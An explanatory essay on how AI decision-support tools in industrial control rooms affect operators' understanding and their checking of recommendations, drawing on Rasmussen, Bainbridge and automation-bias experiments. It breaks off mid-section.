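# How AI decision support affects operators' understanding and checking in supervisory control

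## Supervisory control and the three levels at which operators work

Supervisory control means running a process that controls itself most of the time. Operators of power grids, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft spend much of their day monitoring automatic controllers, setting the targets that those controllers hold, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some also have decision support, a tool that gives them a diagnosis, a forecast, a set of options or a recommended action but leaves the decision to them. Having an AI model make the diagnosis could affect both how operators check and what they know about the plant. Checking means looking at system information that could show a diagnosis or recommendation to be wrong. Operators who no longer work out what is wrong may lose the knowledge that this work requires, or never gain it.

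When a chemical plant is running normally, its operator does little by hand. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how local controllers move the valves and motors to absorb expected variation. The operator watches trends on a few screens and occasionally changes a set point (the value a controller tries to hold) or acknowledges an alarm. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) pointed out that such operators get no hands-on feel for the process and know it only through the displays. They also explained that designers need a representative on site because they cannot foresee every disturbance. The operator completes the design for the cases they did not analyse.

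A disturbance begins when a variable crosses a threshold and an alarm goes off. The operator then has to combine several readings into a diagnosis, allow for outside factors such as the weather, and predict what each possible action would do. One fault can set off many alarms. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, consider AI support most useful when many alarms go off within a few minutes, and for junior operators in training.

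### A tank of methanol under nitrogen

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used a simulated formaldehyde plant. The process starts with a storage tank of liquid methanol, which a pump draws out to feed the plant. Nitrogen flows in above the liquid to fill the space it leaves, and a controller adjusts that flow to keep the tank's pressure steady. If the nitrogen flow falls while the pump keeps running, the pressure drops.

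Todd Drennen explains why this is dangerous in *Protect Tanks from Overpressure and Vacuum* (2019), an article in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Liquid leaving a tank creates a vacuum above it, which can be stronger than the tank can withstand. A vacuum breaker (a valve that lets air in) relieves the vacuum, but the air may form a flammable mixture with the vapour. The British safety regulator, HSE, therefore advises keeping a slight positive pressure of inert gas in the tank to keep air out, with a backup supply where the plant needs one. Drennen warns that pressure alarms generally leave too little time to respond. The simulation allowed more time, with each trial lasting 15 to 18 minutes, long enough for people to read a procedure.

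The written procedure for the low-pressure alarm has two troubleshooting steps, then two control actions, then two steps for evaluating the result. One group of participants also had an AI suggestion box. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* that they shortened the procedure for this box, so that it shows the action directly and leaves out the troubleshooting.

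Behind the box sits a dynamic influence diagram, a probability model of the tank that its builders derived from the physical equations and that runs forward in time steps. The model flags readings that do not fit together, such as a controller in automatic mode alongside an abnormally low nitrogen flow. If assuming a particular fault makes the readings consistent again, that fault becomes the diagnosis. The model then scores each possible setting *a* by its expected utility:

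EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here *h* runs over the outcomes (the low-pressure alarm goes off, or it does not), *e* is the current readings, P is the probability of an outcome given those readings, and U is the value of that outcome under the setting being scored. The first model chooses the setting with the highest score, which is a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 5 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error on the simulator, picks an exact figure. If that figure lies outside the range, the box displays only the range.

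This saves the operator a lot of work. But the troubleshooting steps also served as checks, and an operator who follows the instructions in the box can restore the pressure without doing those checks. The full procedure stays on the screen for operators who want it.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave the standard account of how operators handle such a moment. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished three levels of control and matched each to a different way of reading the same instrument.

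Skill-based control is practised action without deliberation. Suppose the nitrogen controller has failed and the operator has spent the last half hour holding the pressure by hand. They glance at the trend, nudge the flow up, and glance again. The reading serves only as a *signal*, a continuous quantity whose distance from the set point guides the next nudge. The operator may be unable to describe how they keep the pressure steady. Operators do less of this work in supervisory control than they did in manual control. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) observe in *Ecological Interface Design* that operators who cannot touch the plant exercise their motor skill on the objects on the screen.

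In rule-based control, the operator recognises a situation and applies a stored response. For example, when the low-flow and low-pressure alarms are on and the valve is in automatic, an operator who has met this situation before, or has the procedure open, switches the valve to manual and enters a flow. Here the reading is a *sign*, which stands for a situation and the action that goes with it, so the operator need not think about gas or liquid. Rules can come from experience, a colleague or a document, and people can usually report which one they used. But Rasmussen argued that signs do not help operators make a new rule or predict how a plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

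Now suppose the operator enters the flow and the valve is open, but the meter still reads close to zero. Knowledge-based control means reasoning from an explicit goal and a model of how the system works. Pressure depends on gas coming in and liquid going out. If the supply behind the valve has failed, opening the valve wider won't help, and the backup supply is slow to start. But the operator can slow the pump to reduce the outflow until the backup nitrogen arrives. The meter reading is now a *symbol*, which the operator can use to reason about cause and effect.

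Researchers cannot tell from a correct action alone which level of control an operator was using. In one of the simulated scenarios, for example, the remedy is to slow the pump, and the participants had a procedure for it. Some may have worked out the remedy by reasoning, while others may have read the step and done it. The log of their actions would look the same in either case.

### What moves an operator from one level to another

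According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the level at which an operator works depends on the combined influence of the task's demands, the operator's experience, and the form in which the display presents information. Practice moves work to lower levels. An operator who takes the tank into manual for the first time may think through every step, but by the twentieth time the pair of alarms is enough to act on. This helps because reasoning is slow and laborious, and its errors can be very large. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely as those of the people who judged by eye.

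Time pressure has the same effect. Gary Klein and his colleagues, whose work Vicente and Rasmussen review, interviewed experts in fire fighting, military operations and engineering design about more than a hundred decisions. They chose non-routine events, where one would expect deliberation, but the experts had often recognised a plausible action and taken it without comparing alternatives. The experts were describing their own thinking after the event, so their accounts may make the process tidier than it was. Still, the pattern makes sense for an operator who has only a few minutes to respond to a falling pressure.

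An operator should move to a higher level when a rule fails. In Rasmussen's flowmeter example, the valve is closed but the meter shows flow, so the operator follows the usual rule and recalibrates the meter. If the meter still shows flow, the operator wonders whether there is a leak.

Moving up a level is hard. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, operators judged the amount of cooling water from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This rule worked when the system was in its usual state, but it failed once the water began to boil, and they inferred that there was plenty of water in a vessel that was mostly full of steam. One of them later told Congress that they had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen took this as an example of how difficult it is to stop looking for a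 rule that does not exist. He also thought that people in the middle of a line of reasoning seldom go back and try another.

Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Erik Hollnagel in which control engineers ran a simulated process. The engineers tended to treat the process as if its physical layout matched the picture on the display, and disregarded how it functioned, though they presumably knew better. Whether people use what they know depends a good deal on the display in front of them.

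A nitrogen failure may be new to the operator, but the designers anticipated it and wrote a procedure. Other events are new to both. Drennen mentions one that the industry's venting standard does not explicitly cover, in which a vehicle breaks a nozzle at the bottom of a tank and the liquid runs out faster than the pump could draw it. The operator would see the pressure falling even though nitrogen was still flowing in. The fault detection that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe for their tank covers a failed controller and a failed valve, but not a broken nozzle.

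Rasmussen and Goodstein warned in 1987 that advice designers work out beforehand and store in a computer risks "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events". They wanted computers to analyse live data and show operators the results, leaving operators to set the priorities. The influence diagram partly follows this approach, since it calculates from live readings and physical equations, but it still gives the operator an instruction.

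Novices and experts both reason through problems and both work at the lower levels. Experience does let people handle more of their work at the lower levels, and Rasmussen and Goodstein suggest that working through every step from observation to action, which they drew as a "decision ladder", is probably mostly for novices who are unsure how to proceed. But a newcomer with a good procedure works by rule on the first day. Most of Amazu and colleagues' participants were engineering students with 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant, and their task was largely to follow steps. Experts still have to reason, because others turn to them when a procedure doesn't cover the situation.

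Operators do not stay at one level for long. Rasmussen noted under his diagram that the levels are not alternatives, and any realistic task mixes them. The operator at the tank drags a slider by skill and follows the procedure by rule, while also wondering why the nitrogen failed. Thinking about the cause is easy to neglect, but it is the activity most likely to catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Two kinds of understanding

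Operators reasoning at the knowledge-based level draw on two things, both often called "understanding". The first is the *mental model*, the lasting knowledge they build up over months of how the system works (the pump lowers the pressure, nitrogen raises it, the backup starts slowly). The second is *situation awareness*, their grasp of the system's present state and where it is heading. Researchers usually divide situation awareness into perceiving the relevant facts (the nitrogen flow has dropped), understanding them (that is why the pressure alarm went off) and projecting them forward (at this rate the tank will soon be under vacuum).

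An operator can understand how a system works but be unaware of its current state, or the reverse. A veteran who could draw the piping from memory may not have looked at the tank for ten minutes, while a trainee watching the screen may report every value correctly without knowing why slowing the pump would help. Predicting what the tank will do next requires both awareness of its current state and some understanding of how it works, unless a display shows the forecast.

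Studies often measure only one of them, most often situation awareness, using questionnaires or questions asked during a trial. A good score shows that the operator followed the disturbance in that trial. Their ability to handle a different disturbance a year later, with the aid switched off, depends much more on their mental model. An aid could improve situation awareness while weakening the mental model, and this would be hard to detect in a single laboratory session.

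### Degree of automation, complacency and bias

*Degree of automation* means how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. At the tank, an alarm that only signals low pressure is a low degree of automation. A message identifying the failed controller is a higher degree, a recommended nitrogen flow is higher still, and a system that sets the flow itself is near the top. HSE's guidance allows more than one degree for the same job. An operator can turn on the backup gas in response to an alarm, or the system can switch to it automatically.

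Operators still have a task when the degree of automation is higher. Rasmussen and Goodstein noticed that designers who automate a safety action rarely trust the automation completely, so they ask operators to check that it works and intervene if it does not. To do that well, operators need to know why the action exists and when it would be wrong, which is about as much as they would need to know to perform it themselves.

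An incident at a real air-separation plant shows how hard this can be. According to *Shadow operator* (2023), an algorithm changed the plant's load automatically and worked very well most of the time, but it once made a wrong decision that caused a serious nitrogen blockage. The operators on duty did not realize at first that its actions were abnormal, and nobody stopped it until an alarm went off.

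*Complacency* is checking an automatic system too little because it usually works. For example, the operator stops looking at the nitrogen tank because its controller has held the pressure for months and the reactor needs attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It is therefore partly a result of workload, and often isn't laziness.

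*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking information and using one's own judgement. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the nitrogen flow falls, but the operator assumes that all is well because the suggestion box is empty. A *commission error* is following wrong advice. For example, when the nitrogen supply has failed, the operator enters the higher flow suggested in the box and waits, although the flowmeter shows that no gas is arriving.

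Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. They regard the two as overlapping, and attention as central to both.

A skipped check is different from either kind of error. An operator can look at the flowmeter, misread it and follow bad advice. More often, probably, the advice is right, the operator acts on it without looking at anything, and the pressure recovers. Nobody records an error in that case, so the only way to know whether operators are still checking is to watch what they look at.

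## Theory: the decision ladder and when skipping a step is justified

An operator can be justified in acting without checking. Some steps between an alarm and an action are worth taking every time, but others are not worth the effort. Rasmussen's decision ladder separates these steps so that we can identify the ones an operator skipped, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of a check's value.

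### The steps of the ladder

Rasmussen developed the decision ladder in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976), using records of operators talking through their work as they started up thermal power stations. The operators said little about how they reasoned. They mostly stated conclusions, such as the plant's condition or the next task, and seemed to know what was going on without working it out. Rasmussen called these conclusions "states of knowledge". He arranged them in the order a novice would have to reach them, and put between each pair the mental activity that leads from one to the next.

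He admitted that the operators may just have found it hard to keep talking, though he thought it more likely that they had no words for much of what they were doing. So the ladder is not a record of anyone's thoughts. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) describes it as a template for the work that a decision requires, whoever does it and by whatever method. A machine can therefore do some of the steps.

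The operator climbs the left leg of the ladder to analyse the situation, weighs goals at the top, and comes down the right leg to plan and act. Here is the full sequence for the methanol tank when the nitrogen supply has failed.

| Step | Question | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Does anything need doing? | The low-pressure alarm goes off. |
| Observe | What is going on? | The pressure is falling and the pump is running. The nitrogen valve is open, but the flowmeter reads close to zero. |
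| Identify the state | What lies behind it? | No gas is coming through an open valve, so the supply has probably failed. |
| Judge the consequences | What will the effect be? | The tank will go under vacuum. The vacuum breaker will let in air, which may form a flammable mixture. |
| Weigh the goals | Which goal comes first? | The plant needs methanol, but the tank needs the pump to slow down. Protecting the tank comes first. |
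| Choose a target state | Where should the system be? | At a slight positive pressure, with less methanol leaving. |
| Plan | What should change, and how? | Slow the pump at once, then bring in the backup nitrogen, which takes time to arrive. |
| Act | | The operator moves the pump's slider, opens the backup and watches the pressure. |

Even a careful operator does not have to finish each step before starting the next. For a major disturbance, Rasmussen and Goodstein propose that operators first ask whether to move the plant to a safer state, then whether other equipment can do the job, and only then look for the broken part. An operator who slows the pump before finding out why the nitrogen stopped has postponed part of the diagnosis. That is reasonable because slowing the pump helps whether the supply tank is empty or a pipe is blocked.

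### An expert's shortcut

Skilled operators only occasionally go through every step. Rasmussen described two kinds of shortcut. In a *shunt*, a single activity gives a result from further along the ladder. For example, the operator looks at the screen and sees a supply failure, where a novice would see four separate readings. In a *leap*, the operator goes from one state of knowledge to another with no activity in between, as when the thought "supply failure" brings "slow the pump" to mind. Naikar treats these shortcuts as rule-based control. In skill-based control, the operator goes straight from the alert to the action, across the bottom of the ladder.

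An expert at the tank might use both within a few seconds. She looks, recognises a supply failure and reaches for the pump. She does not stop to think about vacuum or flammable vapour, or to weigh production against safety, because she did so in earlier episodes and her conclusions still apply.

Experts can also start partway along the ladder or go through it backwards. If an operator knows that a crew is working on the nitrogen line, she may already have the pump in mind before any alarm goes off, and check the flowmeter to see whether it is time to act.

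In Klein's account of expert decisions, which Naikar compares with the ladder, an expert who recognises a situation as typical knows what to do, and also which cues matter, which goals are realistic and what ought to happen next. That expectation gives her a check that takes almost no effort. For example, after slowing a pump, she expects the pressure to level off. If it keeps falling, she has reason to think again.

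This only works if she notices. Rasmussen found that operators reasoned in detail only when they recognised some uncertainty or ambiguity. Otherwise they skipped ahead, or accepted a conclusion and stopped there. He and a colleague also analysed 40 records of technicians tracing faults in electronic equipment. In ordinary workshop conditions, the technicians relied on familiar routines of quick measurements, even when thinking about the readings they already had would have led them to the fault sooner. They reasoned carefully when taking a reading was unpleasant or risky.

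### A shortcut created by a recommendation

Suppose the same alarm goes off for an operator who has the AI suggestion box, and the box shows a nitrogen flow of 4 to 5 cubic metres an hour. The operator enters 4.5, going almost straight from the alert to the action. In a sense, the influence diagram carried out the steps in between, since it took in the readings, tested them for a fault and scored the possible settings, but the operator sees only the last result.

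The two operators' actions would look the same in a log, but the expert's shortcut is based on her own experience and the other operator's on the machine's analysis. If someone asked the expert why she slowed the pump, she could probably fill in most of the missing steps. The other operator would have to get them from the display or do the diagnosis themselves.

The operator's knowledge of the tank matters most when the advice is wrong. Suppose the model mistakes the supply failure for a failed controller. The operator enters the flow, but no gas arrives. They will notice quickly if they expected the flowmeter reading to rise, but the box does not include this, so they have to know enough about the tank to expect it themselves.

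The two people probably also learn different things from repetition. Someone who handles twenty supply failures unaided practises connecting a pattern of readings with a remedy, while someone who follows twenty recommendations practises entering a recommended number in a field. This is an inference from the ladder, and experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is.

Operators relied on other people's analysis long before AI. Rasmussen's 1976 diagram included a path from an identified state to a procedure by way of a written instruction, but the operator still has to decide which written procedure applies. Rasmussen and Goodstein described this as a common division of labour in high-risk plants. The designer works out countermeasures for labelled events, such as a large or a small break in a steam pipe, and the operators diagnose which event they are facing, because the symptoms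 vary too much for the designer to list. The suggestion box also supplies the diagnosis. Rasmussen and Goodstein had seen a move in that direction after the Three Mile Island accident, when some people advocated procedures that lead operators from symptoms to a response. Rasmussen and Goodstein compared these procedures to a naturalist's field guide, which can be used to identify a bird by matching its features, without knowing much about birds.

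The machine's shortcut may still be the better of the two. It uses physical equations and every reading the model receives, whereas a trainee has no experience of supply failures to draw on. But operators often have information that the model lacks, such as which equipment the maintenance crew took out of service that morning.

### Sending operators back up the ladder

Although the full sequence is mostly for novices, Rasmussen and Goodstein saw good reason to make experienced operators use it more, because an expert's quick responses do not cover every situation. They wanted the display to make operators aware of the risk in a hasty response and then help them reason through the problem.

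Advice that designers prepare beforehand works against this. Rasmussen and Goodstein warned that it can give trivial answers to common faults and wrong answers to rare ones. Operators can also lose confidence in it. Rasmussen and Goodstein also objected to treating instructions as orders. Real events vary more than the designer's categories do, and the equipment available on a given day depends on repairs and on mistakes made during them. An operator who has to adapt an instruction needs to know the assumptions behind it. At the tank, "raise the nitrogen flow" works only if there is nitrogen behind the valve. Rasmussen and Goodstein cited studies in which the information needed to carry out a procedure was typically not enough to notice and recover from an error.

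They proposed instead to give operators the designer's models and the computing power to run them on live data. The computer would test whether the sensor readings agree with one another and with basic physics, track mass and energy, and identify where the plant departs from normal. It would show these results in neutral terms at each stage of the diagnosis, so that operators could compare them with their own judgement.

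A mass balance for the tank shows how this differs from a recommendation. It compares the amount of methanol that has left the tank with the amount that went through the pump. If a vehicle breaks the nozzle at the bottom of the tank, the level falls faster than pumping can explain, and the display shows that methanol is missing. Unlike the builders of the suggestion box, the display's designers did not need to foresee the collision.

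Operators also need to know the reasons for the design, for example when deciding whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks an unsafe action. These reasons are harder to provide. Engineering manuals explain how a pump behaves but seldom why the designers installed a particular interlock. Rasmussen and Goodstein noted that when a plant asks its supplier, the one person who knew may have moved to another job.

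Rasmussen and Goodstein named one of the approach's drawbacks. The computer saves operators the work of combining readings, but they have to find the right display or enter the right database query. When several alarms are going off, that could take longer than reading a recommendation. Rasmussen and Goodstein argued from engineering experience and reported no experiment comparing the two kinds of support.

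They also accepted that when the time to react is very short, or the consequences are too serious to leave to human control, the designer should automate the response or order operators to follow an emergency procedure strictly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The tank's vacuum breaker is an automatic response of this kind, since it opens without waiting for a diagnosis. An operator with fifteen minutes to spare has time for some reasoning, but fifteen seconds is too short for a display of the designer's models to help.

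### The practice that automation takes away

Operators can use the designer's models only if they know the process well enough to reason with them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation removes the practice through which operators would learn the process. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks are often the hard ones, and operators now have less experience when they take them on.

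Bainbridge based her argument on how people acquire and keep knowledge. People develop knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and finding out whether it worked, and they retrieve it more easily the more often they use it. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

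She made a similar point about situation awareness. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could supervise a computer that decides better than they do. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, the person cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", and concluded that where operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, it should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even at some loss of efficiency. That conclusion seems too strong for the tank, because testing a recommendation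 is often easier than reproducing it, provided the operator knows where to look. No operator could redo the influence diagram's calculations while the pressure falls, but anyone can look at the flowmeter to see whether gas is arriving.

Her paper discusses advice to operators only briefly. She wrote that operators who follow advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who can work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". Yet their employers rely on their intelligence in cases the instructions don't cover. So the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most operator training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, if that idea seemed laughable, giving them time on a simulator.

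Bainbridge made an exception for work where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of experience thinking about the process as part of their normal work. An AI tool that supplies the diagnoses could therefore damage operators' knowledge most in a busy control room, where it takes over reasoning they would otherwise do every day. Bainbridge had experimental evidence for the limits of attention and memory, but her case that operators lose diagnostic knowledge was based largely on reasoning.

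### The arithmetic of a check

Checking can keep up operators' knowledge, but it takes time and attention, so checking everything is not always justified. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

A simple inequality sets out the trade. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals this when it is wrong, *L* the loss that the operator avoids by finding out, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, checking pays when

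p × d × L > c

The operator pays *c* every time but gets *L* back only when the advice is wrong and the check exposes it. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from any plant. Suppose the advice is wrong once in 200 times, a check catches 60% of the errors, a wrong setting costs 1,200 seconds of lost production, and a look at the flowmeter and the pump costs the equivalent of 8 seconds. Then

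1/200 × 0.6 × 1,200 = 3.6 < 8

and an operator who skips the check comes out ahead on average. Now suppose a wrong setting could shut the plant for 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. The left side rises to 300 and checking pays many times over. The break-even loss is about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes.

However, an average error rate can hide large differences between faults. Suppose 98% of alarms come from common faults, for which the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, and 2% come from rare faults, for which it is wrong once in five. Overall, the advice is still wrong about once in 200 times. But with a loss of 1,200 seconds, a check on a common fault is worth 0.7 seconds and a check on a rare one is worth 144. This example illustrates Rasmussen and Goodstein's warning about rare events. The best policy would be to check only the rare faults, but an operator has to do part of the diagnosis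 to know that a fault is rare.

The value of *d* depends on the operator as well as the instrument. An operator can recognize a supply failure from an open valve with no flow only if they know what that combination means. If the loss is 4,000 seconds and the other figures stay the same, a check is worth 12 seconds when *d* is 0.6, and the operator should make it. If their understanding fades until *d* is 0.2, the check is worth 4 seconds, and skipping it is justified.

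That operator is right to skip the check, because they can no longer tell much from the readings. But the plant is worse off. Checking used to stop six in ten wrong recommendations, and now they all get through. Telling the operator to check more would achieve little. Training, or a display that made the missing gas obvious, would raise *d* and make the check worth the 8 seconds it takes.

The inequality also applies to each alarm separately, so it leaves out Bainbridge's point that a check is practice as well as protection. In the first example, the check took 4.4 seconds more than it was expected to save. If each look at the flowmeter preserves knowledge worth more than those 4.4 seconds to the plant over the coming years, the operator should look. But the operator has to spend the time now, with other alarms waiting, while the benefit comes later and perhaps to someone else.

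### Complacency measured against an optimal observer

Similar reasoning applies to how often an operator should look at an instrument when nothing seems wrong. In an early experiment by John Senders, five people watched a bank of six dials, and the faster a dial's pointer fluctuated, the more often they glanced at it. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated the experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment. Looking less often at a slow pointer is sensible because it will not have moved far since the last glance. An operator who seldom looks at a steady reading may therefore be distributing their attention well.

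Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki drew the consequence for complacency. Operators are complacent, on their view, only if they sample an instrument less often than an optimal observer would, someone who divides limited attention so as to keep the total expected cost as low as possible. Such an observer will still miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. So a missed failure does not prove complacency, and investigators who infer one from the other blame the operator for what may be, in a passage of theirs that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, "the fault of poor systems design". (Aerossurance is an aviation consultancy.)

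Applying this standard requires working out the optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than the optimum, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring, one would expect their efficiency to fall.

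In that model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This can be consistent with the inequality above, where a lower *p* makes a check less valuable, if a missed failure causes a large enough loss. Reliability changes the decision only when the stakes are moderate. With a loss of 100,000 seconds, cutting the advice's error rate tenfold, to one in 2,000, reduces the value of a check from 300 seconds to 30, which is still well above 8.

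The standard is fairer to operators than counting the failures they miss, but it is hard to use outside a laboratory. An experimenter decides how often the aid fails and how serious a failure is, but in a control room nobody knows *p* for faults that have not happened yet.

### Trust as a stand-in for the calculation

Operators at work go by how far they trust the aid rather than by multiplying probabilities. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) proposes that two feedback loops control that trust. In the first, each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust a little, and the operator puts less effort into cross-checking the next one. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort reinforces the habit, and checking continues to decline. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can go on. The second loop starts when the aid fails, which lowers trust and leads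 the operator to check again. Experiments, including the three researchers' own, can test how strong each loop is.

Up to a point this is a reasonable way to learn *p*. An aid that has been right many times deserves fewer checks than a new one. But a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. An aid that is wrong once in 200 times has a 37% chance of making no errors in its first 200 recommendations, so many operators would not yet have seen it fail. An aid that is wrong three times as often, once in 67 times, still has about a 5% chance of making no errors over the same number. At that error rate, the check that was worth 3.6 seconds in the first example is worth nearly 11, and skipping it is no longer justified.

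Another weakness of the loop is that operators can react only to the failures they find out about. Operators who check every recommendation will catch some of the wrong ones before they do any harm, but those who have stopped checking find out only when the plant behaves abnormally. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controllers can hide a fault by compensating for it until they reach their limits. While the fault is hidden, the operator's trust keeps rising.

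## Laboratory experiments that count operators' checks

An operator who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the reading that contradicts it, or may have looked at it and followed the advice anyway. On an ordinary control panel, nobody can tell afterwards which happened. Experimenters can learn more by hiding each reading until the operator clicks on it, so that the computer records which readings the operator opened before accepting a diagnosis.

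### An aid that is usually right

The basic procedure came from aviation psychology. Participants get instruments that are always right and an aid that is right except on a few occasions, when the experimenter makes it fail. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this half that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

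The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Its users missed an average of 2.44 of these, while people without an aid missed 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average works out at 59%.) The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them. On average, they thought its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain why they followed the contradicted ones. The aided group still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with about 84 for the unaided group.

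This is probably the experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, in the paper that later researchers cite for the idea of a commission error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their study in the same terms, with 80 students, half of whom had an aid. The 1999 paper suggested that people who make a commission error might not look for other information, or might look and then discount it. The gauges were always in view, so Skitka had no record of which ones a participant had checked before pressing the wrong button.

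### A space cabin with hidden readings

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology filled this gap with AutoCAMS, a microworld (a simplified computer simulation of a process) based on a spacecraft's life-support system. In the version that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used for *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor.

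When a fault occurs, an alarm lights up and a clock starts. The participant has to work out the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. The alarm then turns green if the repair was correct; otherwise it stays red and the participant has to try again. Meanwhile, the participant also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

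Some participants have an aid that displays a diagnosis as soon as the alarm goes off. To test the diagnosis, they have to click on a tank, a flowmeter or a history graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms. The simplest diagnoses take two readings to confirm, and others take three or four. In the hardest cases, two faults produce the same readings, so participants also have to make two changes to the system and see how it responds.

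The researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required, and derived three measures from the log. The main one is the share of necessary readings opened:

share = (necessary readings opened + necessary control actions made) / (all readings and control actions needed to confirm the diagnosis)

Only a participant's actions between the alarm and the first repair order count. Someone who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. On one of the hardest faults, someone who opens both readings but does not use the controls scores 50%. A looser measure, the share of *relevant* readings opened, also includes readings that are useful but not necessary. The remaining measure is verification time, which runs from the alarm to the first repair order, whether or not that order is correct.

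These measures use a stricter standard than Moray and Inagaki's optimal observer, who skips checks that aren't worth making. They count a check as complete only if it settles the diagnosis, whether or not it was worth making. That is reasonable for this experiment because the researchers had told participants to check every diagnosis. But clicking is more work than glancing at a dial, so people might check more in a control room where the readings are always visible. A click also shows only that the reading appeared on the screen, and the participant may not have looked at it.

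### Eighteen correct diagnoses, then a wrong one

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students in one 4.5-hour session and tested them on the procedures for every fault. The next day they divided the students into four groups of 14. The first group worked by hand throughout. The second had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, the third had an aid that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had an aid that would also carry out those actions once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

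The session consisted of five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The aids came on for the next three blocks and diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, but they misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. Everyone worked by hand again in the last block.

As long as the aids were right, the aided groups diagnosed almost every fault correctly at the first attempt, compared with 91% in the manual group, and they did it faster. The group with the most automated aid was fastest, identifying a fault in 21 seconds on average, against 28 for the other two aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but the group with the most automated aid accepted them sooner.

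Participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall noticeably over two hours of correct diagnoses. The share of relevant readings they opened did fall, apparently because they learned which readings were enough to check a diagnosis and stopped opening the rest. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in efficiency, and the log data support this view, because someone who skips only unnecessary readings can still catch every wrong diagnosis.

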